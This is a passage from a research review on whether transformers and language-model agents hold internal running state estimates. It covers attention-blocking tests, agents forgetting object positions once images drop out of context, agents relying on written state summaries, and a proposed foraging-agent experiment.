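These results come from models several generations old and concern objects that the text names. Small transformers trained on a single task can behave differently. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reviews work in which researchers recovered the board state from a transformer trained on Othello moves, and a running estimate of a hidden process from another transformer. Neither input sequence states the quantity directly. But the Othello network still has access to the earlier moves at every point, so it may recompute the board after each move.

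To find out, an experimenter can let the model read the whole text about the room, then block attention from the question to everything except the last line. The activations at that line were computed while the earlier lines were still readable. If they contain a running estimate, the model can still answer 23. If the model instead adds up the changes on demand, it has access only to the latest change, a rise of 1. The experimenter should also block an equal number of irrelevant lines in another text, because blocking attention may itself disrupt the model, as a blank frame can. A failure with only the last line visible isn't conclusive, since the model may store the estimate at a different position, such as a full stop.

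Deleting the earlier text is easier but tests something else. If the model then processes the shortened text from the beginning, it recomputes the activations at the last line without the earlier lines. Any estimate the original activations held is lost unless the model or someone else wrote it in the remaining text.

*Seeking in Space* (2026) reports a test of this kind with recent models that explore a simulated scene. Older images drop out of the context, while a written record of the model's movements remains. At the end, the researchers asked where each object was relative to the starting point. For objects in images still in the context, the median error was 0.4 to 0.5 metres. Once the images had dropped out, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a position for only 14.6 percent of the objects it had seen, with a median error of 1.4 metres, and Claude Haiku for 47.2 percent, with a median error of 2.1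 metres. The objects had not moved, so writing down each position once would have been enough, but the models seem to have relied on being able to look again.

When agents do receive a written state, they can depend on it heavily. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that act from a short summary that a separate program updates after every step. In a task that involved cleaning an object and putting it away, hiding the entries that showed which objects were already clean cut the success rate from 73 to 4 percent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, but only because the instructions still stated it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents held on to wrong beliefs about their surroundings despite new observations, and did better once the researchers added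 the true state to the text. Adding the true state resembles Harding's "correct" intervention, but it changes the input rather than an internal signal.

Readable context may also help explain why activation edits so often fail to redirect these agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the prompt contains the whole grid at every step, so after an edit at a few positions the model may be able to recover the true state by rereading the grid. In the same paper, giving the agent a passage of reasoning from another decision could redirect it. Repeating the activation edits while blocking attention to the grid would test this explanation.

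### Regulated variables and predicted ones

The table sorts the main experiments by whether the system regulates the variable in question.

| Experiment | Variable | Regulated? | Hidden? | Compared with an internal readout? | Signal altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | Pole angle, cart position | Yes | At most steps | Indirectly | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Ball position | Yes | When out of view | Not on the real robot | No |
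| Pan and colleagues | Walking velocity | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Food, drink, energy, health | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Layout of walls | No | Yes | Yes | Whole memory copied |
| Xie and Alanwar | Presence of a ball | No | Yes | Yes | No, but retrained |
| Tang and colleagues | Contents of boxes | No | No, earlier text readable | Yes | Yes |

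None of these experiments combined hiding a regulated variable while it changed, following it with a readout fixed beforehand, and then altering the signal to see whether the action changed to match. The closest attempts at altering a signal involved variables the system did not regulate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited the recurrent state of a game-playing agent and changed the plan a probe read from it, but the agent could see the whole game. No experiment gave a regulator a false reading and measured how far an internal signal moved, or restored the true reading after an edit to see whether the signal recovered. For transformers, the missing experiment is to block attention to old readings while the model controls something.

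The foraging agents would suit the full test. They eat about once every 95 steps, so an experimenter could hide the food level from the agent for 200 steps and put food in its path in one run but not in another. A fixed readout should then be higher in the run where the agent ate. Copying the signal from that run into the hungry agent should make it stop looking for food, and showing it the true level again should make it resume searching. The agents would first need some training with short gaps in the food-level reading, because they have never been without it.
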